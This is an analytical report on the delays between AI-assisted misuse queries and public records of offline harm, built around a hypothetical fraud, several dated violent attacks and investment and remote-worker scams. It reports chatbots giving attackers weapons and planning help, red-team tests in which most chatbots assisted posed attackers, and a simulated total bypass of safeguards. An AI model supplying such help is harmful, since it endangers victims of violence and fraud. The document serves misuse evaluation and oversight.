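# Time lags between AI-assisted misuse and offline harm, and what a period without incidents shows

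## The four delays between a query and a recorded harm

Some of the very large number of people who use general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude want help with a fraud, an attack or a weapon. Developers test for such misuse before they release a system, and after release they can also look at what people have done with it. They often report that there is no known case of serious misuse after, for example, three months of use. A regulator, a customer or an outside evaluator then has to decide how much weight to give the lack of known cases.

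Developers have made such claims since the early days of language models. When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" after nine months of experience, but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. A recent example is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that was illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Fable had then been out for about three months. Anthropic mentions the safeguards on these models alongside the finding, and they may be the reason for it. But both companies were reporting what they had found by a certain date, and that date matters a great deal for harm that happens away from a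 computer.

### What the provider sees

Some misuse happens within the AI product, where the provider can observe much of it. Anthropic's investigators counted more than 20 organisations targeted by one espionage operation that used Claude to automate its intrusions. Another group stole data in bulk from a software company within hours of first gaining access.

Offline harm requires a person to take the text an AI system supplies and act on it elsewhere, but the provider sees only the exchange with the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accordingly gives misuse monitoring the goal of spotting attempts to reach a model's dangerous capabilities. This is sensible for a developer to monitor, but the number of attempts does not show how many harms follow. In *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, Meyer (2026) describes federal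 investigators who posed as ordinary users and got planning help from four leading chatbots. Their requests succeeded, but no harm was going to follow because they were investigators.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which analyzes more than 200 cases from the public AI Incident Database, uses the term "chain of harm" for the events between a system's deployment and the harmful outcome. In offline misuse, the provider can't see most of these events, and further events must follow the harm before anyone can record that AI was involved.

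### One fraud, followed through

A *misuse query* is a request to an AI system that helps someone prepare a harmful act. Four delays separate the query from a public record of the harm, and a hypothetical fraud shows how they add up.

A chatbot is released to the public on 2 January 2025. On 12 January a man asks it to help write letters from a fake investment firm. He works on the scheme through the spring, and on 9 May a retired teacher sends him her savings. The *preparation delay*, the time from a misuse query to the harmful act or loss, is 117 days in this case, counting from his first request.

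The *discovery delay* runs from the harm to the moment someone recognises it as deliberate. The teacher does not yet know that she has lost anything. When the first payment she expects at the end of June does not arrive, she rings her bank, where a clerk recognises the fraud on 30 June, 52 days after the harm. Epidemiologists make the same distinction for disease. Poole (2010), in *How many are affected?*, separates the time an outcome occurs from the later time when signs and symptoms reveal it.

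The police now know about the fraud, but nothing distinguishes it from other frauds. They identify the man in the autumn, search his laptop, and find his saved conversations with the chatbot on 18 November. The *attribution delay*, from recognition of the harm until an investigator or the provider establishes that the perpetrator used AI, is 141 days. The conversations are an *AI trace*, meaning evidence of AI use such as a chat log, a record on a seized device or an admission. *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) reports that Florida prosecutors used such a trace in an affidavit, quoting a murder suspect's alleged questions to ChatGPT.

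In the invented case, prosecutors withhold the evidence until they file charges on 3 March 2026. The *disclosure delay* is the time from the finding until the public or an outside evaluator can learn of it. Here it adds 105 days, for a total of 415. At every check before the charges were filed, the developer could have truthfully reported "no known case".

| Check after release | State of the fraud | Who knows that AI was involved |
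|---|---|---|
| 3 months (2 April 2025) | Letters drafted, no money lost | The man |
| 6 months (2 July 2025) | Bank recognised the fraud two days earlier | The man |
| 12 months (2 January 2026) | Police have the conversations | The man and the police |
| 14 months (3 March 2026) | Prosecutors have filed charges | Anyone who reads the charges |

Real cases do not always follow this order. A provider may hold the trace before the harm occurs. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already deactivated the account of the 18-year-old who later attacked a school in British Columbia. In such a case, attribution could take only hours, but disclosure would still depend on what the company or the police chose to publish.

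That dependence can delay an outside evaluator by most of a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, which instead publishes misuse reports from time to time. The company lists threat reports from March, August and November 2025, then none until September 2026. Combs (2026) covered the September report on the 10th of that month in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*. An operation that Anthropic shut down in December 2025 may therefore have gone about nine months without a public description, though the company says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It also says it picks the most notable and novel cases, so a routine fraud might never appear. Partnership on AI, a non-profit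 that works on responsible AI practice, says more generally that policymakers, academics and civil society groups have limited visibility into how people use models and into serious incidents.

### Which query starts the clock

The man in the example made many requests, so his preparation delay depends on which one it is counted from, and 117 days is only one possible figure. Suppose that on 20 February the chatbot wrote the prospectus that later convinced the teacher, and that on 5 May it helped him answer her last doubts. The delay is then 78 days from the decisive query and four days from the last one.

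The difference can be much larger in real logs. The man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT his last question about three minutes before the attack, according to Mother Jones's reconstruction. The messages in Florida Phoenix's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) go back to March 2024. The early ones include suicidal admissions, and readers could reasonably disagree about which message in those thirteen months was the first misuse query.

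The last query attracts attention for the same reason that people take a light switch for the sole cause of the light. As Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, the switch is usually the final thing to act, although the wiring, the power supply and the bulb are just as necessary. Their contrasting example is a head injury that permanently disturbs someone's balance and, many years later, contributes to a fall on an icy path and a broken hip. In the version of the model that Poole discusses, the outcome occurs at the instant the final component acts, so the delay from that component is zero by definition. An analyst who always measures from the last contribution will find short lags regardless of when the earlier contributions were made.

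For a claim about a quiet period, the decisive query is the best starting point because that is when the system gave the help. It is also the hardest to date, because someone has to read the log and judge which answer mattered. The first and last misuse queries give its earliest and latest possible times. When a news story gives a lag in minutes, it helps to know which query the reporter counted from.

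### Assisted is not the same as caused

A harm is AI-assisted if the perpetrator used AI in preparing it. Whether AI also caused the harm depends on what would have happened without it. Rothman and Greenland define a cause as something without which the event would not have occurred at all, or would have occurred later. If the fraudster would otherwise have written his own letters and reached the teacher in July instead of May, the chatbot counts as a cause of the loss in May, even though the teacher would have lost her money either way.

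Poole gives a similar medical example. A woman with a certain gene deletion develops liver cancer at the end of year four; without the deletion, she would have developed it at the end of year eight. The deletion raises her risk over six years, but not over two years, when she remains cancer-free either way, or over twelve, when she develops cancer either way. If AI mainly speeds up harmful projects, its effect will likewise appear at some follow-up lengths and not at others, and the person who picks the length may not notice that this choice determines whether an effect appears.

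The usual measure of the causal part is uplift, which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines as the risk with the AI assistant deployed minus the risk without it. Anthropic uses the word in a similar sense. A single incident cannot establish that difference, even with a record of AI use, and the record may not even tie the user to the harm. Prosecutors in California used a man's ChatGPT logs in the trial over the fire that became the Pacific Palisades blaze. *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the jury split 10–2 in favour of the defence and that one juror thought the logs proved nothing.

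A single AI-assisted case is enough to end a period without incidents, but it does not show that the system increased total harm.

### Three explanations of a quiet window

An *observation window* is the period after deployment over which someone has looked for incidents, and a *quiet window* is an observation window in which nobody recorded one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, in which Anthropic's blocking filters did not run on its human feedback platforms. The setting that turned them off also stopped flagged exchanges from reaching any reviewer, so those months did not count as a quiet window at the time, because nobody was looking for incidents. Anthropic later ran a model over every human message from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and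 all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate test attacks. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This search provides some evidence about queries on those platforms, but not about harms in the world. Anthropic also corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

Even when someone has searched properly for incidents in a given period and found none, there are three possible explanations. One is that no harm was under way, perhaps because nobody tried, the safeguards worked, or those who got help lost interest. Developers hope for this explanation, and it may often be right.

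Harm may also still be on its way, in one of the four delays. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and they note that such an effort may take months. In one of their simulations, the safeguards fail completely when a method of bypassing them on any question becomes available, and the estimated risk crosses the developer's threshold three months later. They see this lag as useful because it leaves time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. But it also makes an absence of incidents a less reliable sign of safety, since months without incidents could directly follow a total failure of the safeguards. The parameters are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy. The simulation also stops at the successful act, so it leaves out the time needed for discovery, attribution and disclosure.

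The remaining explanation is that harm happened but nobody linked it to AI. The victim may never report it, or the police may have no reason to look at chat logs. Hoffmann points out that outside observers generally cannot tell which underlying model a harmful system used, and that the AI Incident Database depends on journalists. To support a claim about a particular model, a trace of AI use therefore has to identify that model.

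Waiting longer can reveal delayed harm, but not harm that nobody will ever link to AI. If investigators never found the chats, even ten years without a recorded incident would be weak evidence that no harm had occurred. To tell these explanations for a quiet period apart, an evaluator needs to estimate both the share of harms that would ever be linked to AI and the distribution of delays. The distribution gives the share of harms that would have come to light within one month, three months, a year and so on, if all of them left a trace. An average delay is not enough, because a few very slow cases may matter most. The evaluator also needs to account for when people made the misuse queries. If the queries arrive evenly over a three-month window, the typical one has had only about six weeks to lead to anything visible.

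The other estimate is the *trace probability*, the chance that a harm, once it has occurred, is ever recognised and linked to AI use. Suppose the trace probability is one half, and a tenth of the harms set in motion during a three-month window would be recorded by its end if every harm left a trace. Each harm then has a one in twenty chance of being recorded by the end of the window.

That sum depends on slow harms leaving traces as often as quick ones, which is doubtful. Eleftheria Online's *Οι «εξομολογήσεις» μας στα chatbots δεν είναι τόσο ιδιωτικές όσο νομίζουμε*, a Greek account of an American newspaper's review of court cases, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic usually erase deleted conversations from their servers within 30 days. If a fraudster deletes his chats in January and takes the money in May, the provider has probably erased its copy by then.

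## Measuring the delay in violent attacks

Police usually recognise a bombing or a school shooting as deliberate within hours, so violent attacks have almost no discovery delay. The other three delays can still be long. Several attacks since 2025 left dated records of AI use, and three are documented in enough detail to trace from an early query to the public record. Much of that detail comes from criminal complaints, lawsuits and chat logs that journalists obtained, and some of it is disputed.

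### Palm Springs

On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured other people and wrecked the building. Prosecutors later charged a man from Washington state with supplying him with chemicals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges*, the accused man stayed at the bomber's house from 25 January to 8 February, and records from an AI chat application show the bomber researching explosives three days before the visit. This dates the query to 22 January and gives a preparation delay of 115 days.

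The 115 days are counted from a single exchange that prosecutors chose to cite. The bomber may have consulted the application earlier or later, and the physical preparations may have begun long before that exchange. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) report in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* that the alleged supplier bought chemicals online in several transactions from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is unclear whether he had any attack in mind then. Investigators also say that the two men ran experiments during the visit and that the supplier paid for another shipment days before the bombing. A chatbot can answer a question in seconds, but it could not do this physical work, which took up at least part of the 115 days.

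The Justice Department announced the charges on 4 June, only 18 days after the attack, and mentioned the AI records. Investigators found those records during that time, but the announcement does not give the date, so the 18 days cannot be divided into separate attribution and disclosure delays. The whole sequence, from query to public record, took 133 days.

Someone who checked the application's record on 22 April, three months after the query, would have found no attack because it had not happened yet. By 22 May the bombing was national news, but the public did not yet know that the bomber had used AI. Even after the announcement, the case was of limited use in judging any one system, because neither the Justice Department nor Ding and colleagues name the application. The case also does not show that the chatbot made the attack possible. The bomber allegedly had a collaborator whose home,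 according to the complaint, contained handwritten notes on explosives.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. After human reviewers examined the account, the company banned it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person, then 18, killed her mother and brother at home and six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. Published accounts give only the month of the ban, so the delay between the ban and the attack can only be narrowed to 225 to 254 days. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) rounds this to eight months.

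*ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes how she moved to a second account after the ban and kept returning to the subject of violence, with some questions coming just before the attack. A later Mother Jones article mentions requests for practical help with weapons in September and December 2025. The delay is eight months if measured from the ban, about five months from the September request, about two months from the December request, and close to zero from the last question.

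People disagree about whether the messages of June 2025 were preparation for this attack. Mother Jones reports that they named a shopping mall as the target, not a school. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning at the time. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) summarises a November court filing in which OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

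The plaintiffs, who include victims' families and the provincial government, allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company's global affairs team overruled such recommendations. OpenAI denies this, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for the failure to alert police (Fortune, 2026).

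An evaluator can use the dates without settling that dispute. The company saw a warning in June, and for the next eight months it could truthfully have said that it knew of no harm connected with the account.

OpenAI's filing also gives figures for how often she used ChatGPT. The account averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025, then about three a day from November, a drop of nine-tenths in the three months before the attack. OpenAI offers the decline as part of its defence. It is also a reason not to assume, when judging a period without incidents, that a user who goes quiet has given up.

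These averages add up to roughly 9,400 messages, close to OpenAI's total, which suggests that the company counted only the messages she wrote. The provincial government and the school district say the sealed history contains more than 29,000 messages. Their figure probably includes ChatGPT's replies, though replies alone may not explain the whole difference.

### How the Tumbler Ridge chats became public

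OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days after the attack, according to a CBC report that Mother Jones cites. The company could act quickly because it already had a record of the first account. O'Leary told the ministers that it found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, despite having a system meant to catch banned users who return.

The public learned of the ban from the Wall Street Journal. Mother Jones puts this 11 days after the attack, but it may have been ten in local time, because Bloomberg Law's report is timestamped 00:30 UTC on 21 February, when it was still 20 February in North America. In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary disclosed that a second account existed but did not describe its contents.

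That information took much longer to emerge. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for the attacker's interactions with its products. When the company did not comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September, which OpenAI challenged in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general also said that the company had refused to give the chats to the provincial government, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

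Mother Jones published the first account of the chats' contents on 24 September, 226 days after the attack. CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. The office of Canada's AI minister said he had not known about the specific conversations before then. The RCMP would not say directly whether it had seen them, but said that every company that had received its requests had complied. The police may therefore have had the chats for months before the minister learned what they contained.

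OpenAI also asked a federal court in California to keep the chat history sealed, arguing in part that its release could affect the police investigation. The judge rejected the request on 3 December, allowing only narrow redactions and noting that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* gives 8 December as the date for unsealing the documents, 301 days after the attack.

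The disclosure delay in this case depends on what an evaluator needs to know. The attacker's use of ChatGPT was public within 11 days, which was enough to end a quiet window. But until late September, outsiders could not begin to judge whether the chats had helped her.

A related prosecution shows that official records can leave out an attacker's use of AI. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Washington state who had allegedly given the attacker advice and money during the last six months of her life. The accused has pleaded not guilty. Mother Jones reports that the court documents quote the pair's messages on Discord, a chat platform, but do not mention ChatGPT. A researcher who relied on those documents would have recorded an attack with a human helper and no AI.

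### Florida State University

The man accused of the shooting at Florida State University (FSU) on 17 April 2025 has pleaded not guilty. His messages to ChatGPT run from March 2024 to minutes before the attack. The two outlets that studied the logs most closely give different times for his last question, 11:53 in Mother Jones and 11:54 in Florida Phoenix.

Their message counts seem to differ much more. Mother Jones reports more than 6,600 messages in the 12 months before the attack, while Florida Phoenix reports more than 13,000 since March 2024. Mother Jones probably counted only what the man wrote, while Florida Phoenix counted the messages "between" him and the chatbot. If ChatGPT replied once to each of 6,600 prompts, the total would be 13,200. Neither outlet says this, but it explains the gap well enough without assuming that one of them had a fuller log.

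Many of the prompts were about homework, clothes or relationships. About a year before the attack, the man asked whether the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing might have been justified. One month before, he described a different kind of attack, involving a vehicle, and asked for examples of terrorist mass shootings. On the morning of the attack, he asked 19 questions about firearms and mass shootings in just under three hours.

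His question about Oklahoma City is a warning sign in hindsight, but he wasn't asking for help with anything. The preparation delay is probably a month or a few hours, measured from his first request for help. Thirteen months is how long he had been using ChatGPT.

OpenAI says that it learned of the attack in late April 2025, identified an account it believed to be the suspect's and passed the information to the police. It did not tell Florida Phoenix the date on which it contacted the police. If it contacted them before the end of April, attribution took at most 13 days. The logs became public in April 2026, after the local state attorney's office gave them to journalists, so the disclosure delay was about eleven months.

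During those months OpenAI knew of a serious case whose details outsiders could not examine. Mother Jones points out that the company apparently knew about the FSU suspect's use of ChatGPT in June 2025, when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account. An evaluator with a right to question the company could have learned of the FSU chats at about that time, instead of waiting for the logs to be published the following spring.

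OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity. The widow of one victim sued the company in May 2026. In November, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss several amended suits over the shooting (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If OpenAI is right about the answers, the attack might have happened the same way without AI.

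### The three cases compared

| | Palm Springs | Tumbler Ridge | Florida State University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest date on record | 22 January 2025 (chat about explosives) | June 2025 (account banned) | March 2024 (first messages of any kind) |
| Last known query | Not reported | Just before the attack | About three minutes before the attack |
| Attack | 17 May 2025 | 10 February 2026 | 17 April 2025 |
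| Longest measurable preparation delay | 115 days | About 8 months from the ban | About 13 months, though probably a month or less |
| Discovery delay | None | None | None |
| Link to AI established | By 4 June 2025 (18 days or less) | By about 12 February 2026 (2 days) | Late April 2025 (13 days or less, if OpenAI identified the account that month) |
| AI use made public | 4 June 2025 | Ban: 20 or 21 February 2026. Contents: from 24 September 2026 | Logs: April 2026 |
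| Earliest date to that publication | 133 days | About 8 months to news of the ban, about 15 to the contents | About 2 years |

In each case, it took about three weeks or less to establish the link to AI. These were major crimes with an identified suspect, so investigators had strong reason to search accounts and devices. A less serious crime, or one in which the culprit had deleted the chats long before, might not be linked to AI as quickly, or at all.

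The delay before disclosure varied much more, from 18 days at most in Palm Springs to about eleven months for the FSU logs. This seems to depend on whether someone who had the chats also had a reason to publish them. In Palm Springs, prosecutors needed evidence to support an arrest, and they used the AI records to describe what the bomber was doing just before his alleged supplier arrived. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was dead, so there was no trial where prosecutors could present her chats, and OpenAI resisted their release. In the FSU case the defendant was alive, but the logs still took almost a year to reach the press, so an evaluator can't assume that a prosecution will bring the AI evidence out quickly.

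Enforcement records can also be misleading. In the Tumbler Ridge case, such a record would have shown that a violation was found and an account was closed eight months before the attack.

### Shorter delays, and a stabbing in Finland

Some attacks come within days of the first known query. Two doctoral students at the University of South Florida went missing on 16 April 2026. Associated Press' *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, one student's roommate had asked ChatGPT about guns and the disposal of a body in the days before. On 25 April, nine days after the disappearance, prosecutors described the chats in a court filing and brought the roommate before a judge on two murder charges. The allegations had not yet gone to trial, but if they are correct, all four delays fit within about two weeks.

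The police found the evidence before OpenAI did, or at least before OpenAI was ready to discuss it. Three days after the filing, OpenAI said it was looking into the reports and would support the investigation.

Prosecutors also listed questions that the man asked after the crime, on 19 and 23 April. Such questions can be an AI trace, but they can't be used to measure a preparation delay. The same is true of the messages that prosecutors presented in a Tennessee case against a former American football player, who allegedly asked ChatGPT about injuries only hours before his girlfriend was found dead. A database that recorded the first incriminating message in each case, without checking whether it came before or after the killing, would mix preparation with attempts at concealment and make AI-assisted violence look faster than it is.

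The link to AI also came out quickly after a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The driver, a military veteran who died in the explosion, had asked ChatGPT about explosives. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI knew about this before the end of the month and replied that the chatbot had given information already public on the internet and had warned against illegal activity. The case is evidence that attribution can take less than a month, but it can't be used to measure the preparation delay because Mother Jones doesn't report when the driver made his queries.

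In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Finland. Mother Jones, citing a CNN report based on court documents, says that he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to help him prepare, making hundreds of queries. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that he spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the case. The case is one of the more useful ones for measuring delay because the four months cover only his preparation, not all his use of ChatGPT.

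Five attacks now have at least an approximate delay from the first known sign. The delay was a few days for the University of South Florida killings, 115 days for Palm Springs, nearly four months for the Finnish stabbing, about eight months for Tumbler Ridge, and between a few hours and thirteen months for FSU. The median is a little under four months wherever FSU falls in that range. Only one of the five attacks, or two if FSU's delay was under three months, took place within three months of that sign.

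Five cases are far too few to estimate a distribution of delays, and they are not a random sample. All of them became public because somebody found the chats, and the list cannot include slow plots that are still under way. Even so, the cases are enough to reject the idea that AI-assisted violence typically follows within hours of the first request.

### Wider counts of plots

Single cases also tend to become known because they are shocking. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) on 28 October 2026, is more systematic. It focuses on cases in Europe and North America in which terrorist actors used generative AI in an operational role, more than on the widespread use of AI to make or distribute propaganda. It identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in the two regions since the beginning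 of 2025, and covers twelve violent plots that chatbots supported.

That is roughly one plot every two months, but the count could include only plots whose AI use became known. Because it focuses on terrorism and extremism, it might also leave out a school shooter with a personal grievance and no clear ideology, even if the chat logs looked much the same. The twelve plots are therefore better evidence that operational use occurs than of how often it occurs.

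In the first case in the analysis, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he may have used AI in the planning. Because the attack never took place, there is no preparation delay to measure. If the police published the date of the first query, the time from that query to the arrest would be only a minimum for how long the plan would have taken.

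Foiled plots like this one can bias estimates of delay. Longer planning gives the police more time to discover a plot, so the plots that end in an attack tend to be the faster ones. An analyst who leaves out the foiled plots will underestimate how long planning usually takes. Counting the arrest as the attack causes the same error, because most of these plans would have continued for some time. It is better to keep each foiled plot in the dataset and record its delay as at least the time to the arrest.

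Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, has a larger count. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the organisation had identified 30 cases in which AI assisted terrorist plots, with more than 70 deaths in total. One was the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. According to Tech Against Terrorism, a member of the group behind it had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. ICCT's regional focus would exclude that attack, which is one reason the two totals are not estimates of the same thing.

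The regional focus would also exclude some users who have never appeared in a court file. ICCT cites a Cambridge University project whose researchers interviewed Boko Haram militants in West Africa, who said they use AI chatbots a lot, including to improve their attacks. It would be hard to connect their answers to a particular query or attack. Such interviews can't be used to measure the delay, but they suggest that the cases with good dates are only part of the total.

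### Planning times before chatbots

Studies from before chatbots can help show whether delays of several months are unusual. A 2018 FBI study examined how 63 active shooters behaved before their attacks in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Where the researchers could establish the timing, 77% of the shooters spent a week or longer planning and 46% spent a week or longer on practical preparations. In the same year, Bart Schuurman and colleagues found that most of the 55 lone-actor terrorists they analysed were poor at keeping their plans secret and generally gave away their motives or capabilities months or even years in advance.

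The delays in these studies are not directly comparable to those measured from chat logs. The FBI's researchers had to reconstruct when planning began from case files, and Schuurman and colleagues looked at signs that other people could have noticed. A chat log records the time of each request, but it begins only when the person first turns to the chatbot, which may be late in the plan. In Palm Springs, for example, the alleged supplier's purchases began more than two years before the recorded query. The FBI's one-week threshold also provides little information about the slowest cases. Still, both studies suggest that a gap of weeks or months between the first preparations and an attack was normal well before ChatGPT existed.

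The Atlantic Council's *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* argues that the time between radicalisation and action has shortened over the past twenty-five years and that AI could shorten it further. Several threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots can speed up violent thinking and planning. One said that a user can now take minutes to put together a plan that would previously have been beyond them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a similar conclusion after its researchers and CNN posed as would-be attackers and tested ten chatbots. Eight helped in more than half of their responses, Security Management reports.

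These tests measure how quickly a person can get an answer, not how quickly an attack follows. The dated cases give little sign that the whole process now takes minutes or days. The Finnish attacker and the Palm Springs bomber both had access to instant answers and still took almost four months. Attackers spend some of the remaining time obtaining materials and some deciding whether to act at all, which a faster answer may not change much.

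If AI shortens planning, the older studies will overstate the delay, and a period of a given length without incidents will be somewhat stronger evidence than they imply. The studies could instead understate the delay if chatbots mainly draw in people who would otherwise have dropped the idea of an attack. These people start with less knowledge and fewer materials, so they may need longer than the attackers in the older studies.

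## Measuring the delay in fraud campaigns

Each attack in the previous section had a single date, but a fraud campaign can have hundreds. A fraudster can use one set of AI-written scripts or false profiles on many victims, who each pay, notice and report at different times, if at all. A fraud campaign therefore has a range of delays, even when it starts from one misuse query.

One offender can defraud a very large number of people. According to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*, in cases affecting older people, the US Justice Department charged 712 defendants in the year to June 2026 with taking about $4.8 billion from 711,353 victims. That is roughly 1,000 victims per defendant, although a few huge schemes may account for most of the victims.

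Cases from the same fraud operation can also come to light weeks apart. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes a bank account that received money from several victims. In March 2025 the FBI heard from an elderly house buyer in Missouri who had received false instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to that account. In April it learned that a city government in Oregon had lost more than $6 million to the same account. The FBI does not say whether the criminals used AI, but the order of events matters for any campaign, because the discovery delay for one victim had ended before investigators learned of the other's loss.

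A hypothetical campaign shows how the delay affects a check made after three months. On day 0, a scammer asks a chatbot to write the profiles and scripts for a fake trading group, which four people eventually join.

| Victim | First payment | Last payment | Realises | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 20 | Day 20 | Day 24 | Day 25 |
| B | Day 45 | Day 160 | Day 190 | Day 200 |
| C | Day 80 | Day 300 | Day 390 | Never |
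| D | Day 200 | Day 410 | Day 430 | Day 431 |

By day 90, three people have lost money, one of them has reported it, and the fourth has not yet paid. The preparation delay is 20, 45, 80 or 200 days, depending on the victim. For B, C and D, it also depends on which payment is counted, because their losses continue for months. Counting from the query to the first payment gives the shortest delay, but it can mislead if the later payments are larger.

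### An investment scam, stage by stage

Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans more than any other kind of fraud in 2025, with $7.2 billion in reported losses. The FBI calls these scams "long-term" and describes their usual sequence. The scammers make contact by text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, then move the conversation to a messaging platform. They often introduce the victim to a group of supposed investment experts. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which displays false profits, and the scammers offer loans to encourage larger investments. When the victim tries to withdraw, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

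AI can help scammers at several of these points. The FBI mentions false profiles, scripts, celebrity videos and the ability to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. If a scammer uses a chatbot only to write the profiles, the provider may see nothing more in the months before a payment, but it may be able to watch the fraud develop if the chatbot also writes the daily messages.

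The official figures give some evidence about the later stages, but no durations.

| Stage | What the FBI and FTC figures show about timing |
|---|---|
| Preparing the personas | No measured duration |
| First contact to first payment | No measured duration, although the FBI describes the scams as long-term |
| First payment to last | No measured duration. False profits and loans encourage further payments |
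| Last payment to realisation | No measured duration. Many victims are still unaware when the FBI contacts them |
| Realisation to report | Sometimes quick enough for a bank to freeze the money. Many victims never report |

The best evidence on whether victims realise they are being defrauded comes from Operation Level Up, in which the FBI looks for people caught in these scams and warns them. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them did not know about the fraud. The National Law Review reports similar Justice Department figures for the year to June 2026, with 77% of 10,143 victims unaware. The two periods overlap by six months, so both counts probably include some of the same people.

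These percentages describe victims when the FBI called. They do not measure how long the victims had been paying, or how much longer they would have taken to notice. The sample also favours slow scams, because an operation that looks for scams in progress has more days to find one that lasts ten months than one that lasts a week. The 78% is therefore probably higher than the share of all fraud victims who are unaware at a given time. It is still strong evidence that a long discovery delay is common in this kind of scam, because the FBI reached thousands of people who were losing money without realising it.

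Some victims had much more to lose. The FBI says it stopped one from cashing out $750,000 in retirement savings and another from selling her house to invest $500,000. Without the FBI's intervention, the date of the first payment would have been a poor guide to when most of the harm occurred.

Victims may keep losing money after they realise they have been defrauded, because some scammers approach them and offer to recover their losses for a fee. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, involving $1.4 billion, although that total may include money lost in the original fraud. An evaluator who records only one loss per victim would miss the later losses.

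### North Korean remote workers

In North Korea's remote-worker scheme, the victim is an employer who pays a salary to someone using a false identity. According to the FBI, the North Korean government has reportedly sent thousands of people to get remote IT jobs this way and earn money for its weapons programme. Some have also used their access to steal company data. In January 2025 the FBI publicly warned about data extortion by these workers, and that July it warned about the threat they pose to US businesses.

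Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described how some of these workers used Claude to create professional backgrounds, pass technical tests when they applied, and do the work once hired. Some could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without this help. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the authorities.

Anthropic could have a record of a worker's requests while the employer, which could see only a CV, an interview and some working code, still thought it had hired an ordinary member of staff. The chats alone would not necessarily show which company had hired the worker, when it had first paid a salary, or whether it had since become suspicious.

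An evaluator would need those dates to measure the preparation delay, which ends with the first salary payment, and the discovery delay, which starts then. Each payday after the first adds to the loss. Anthropic described the operation as a whole and did not report these dates for a named worker.

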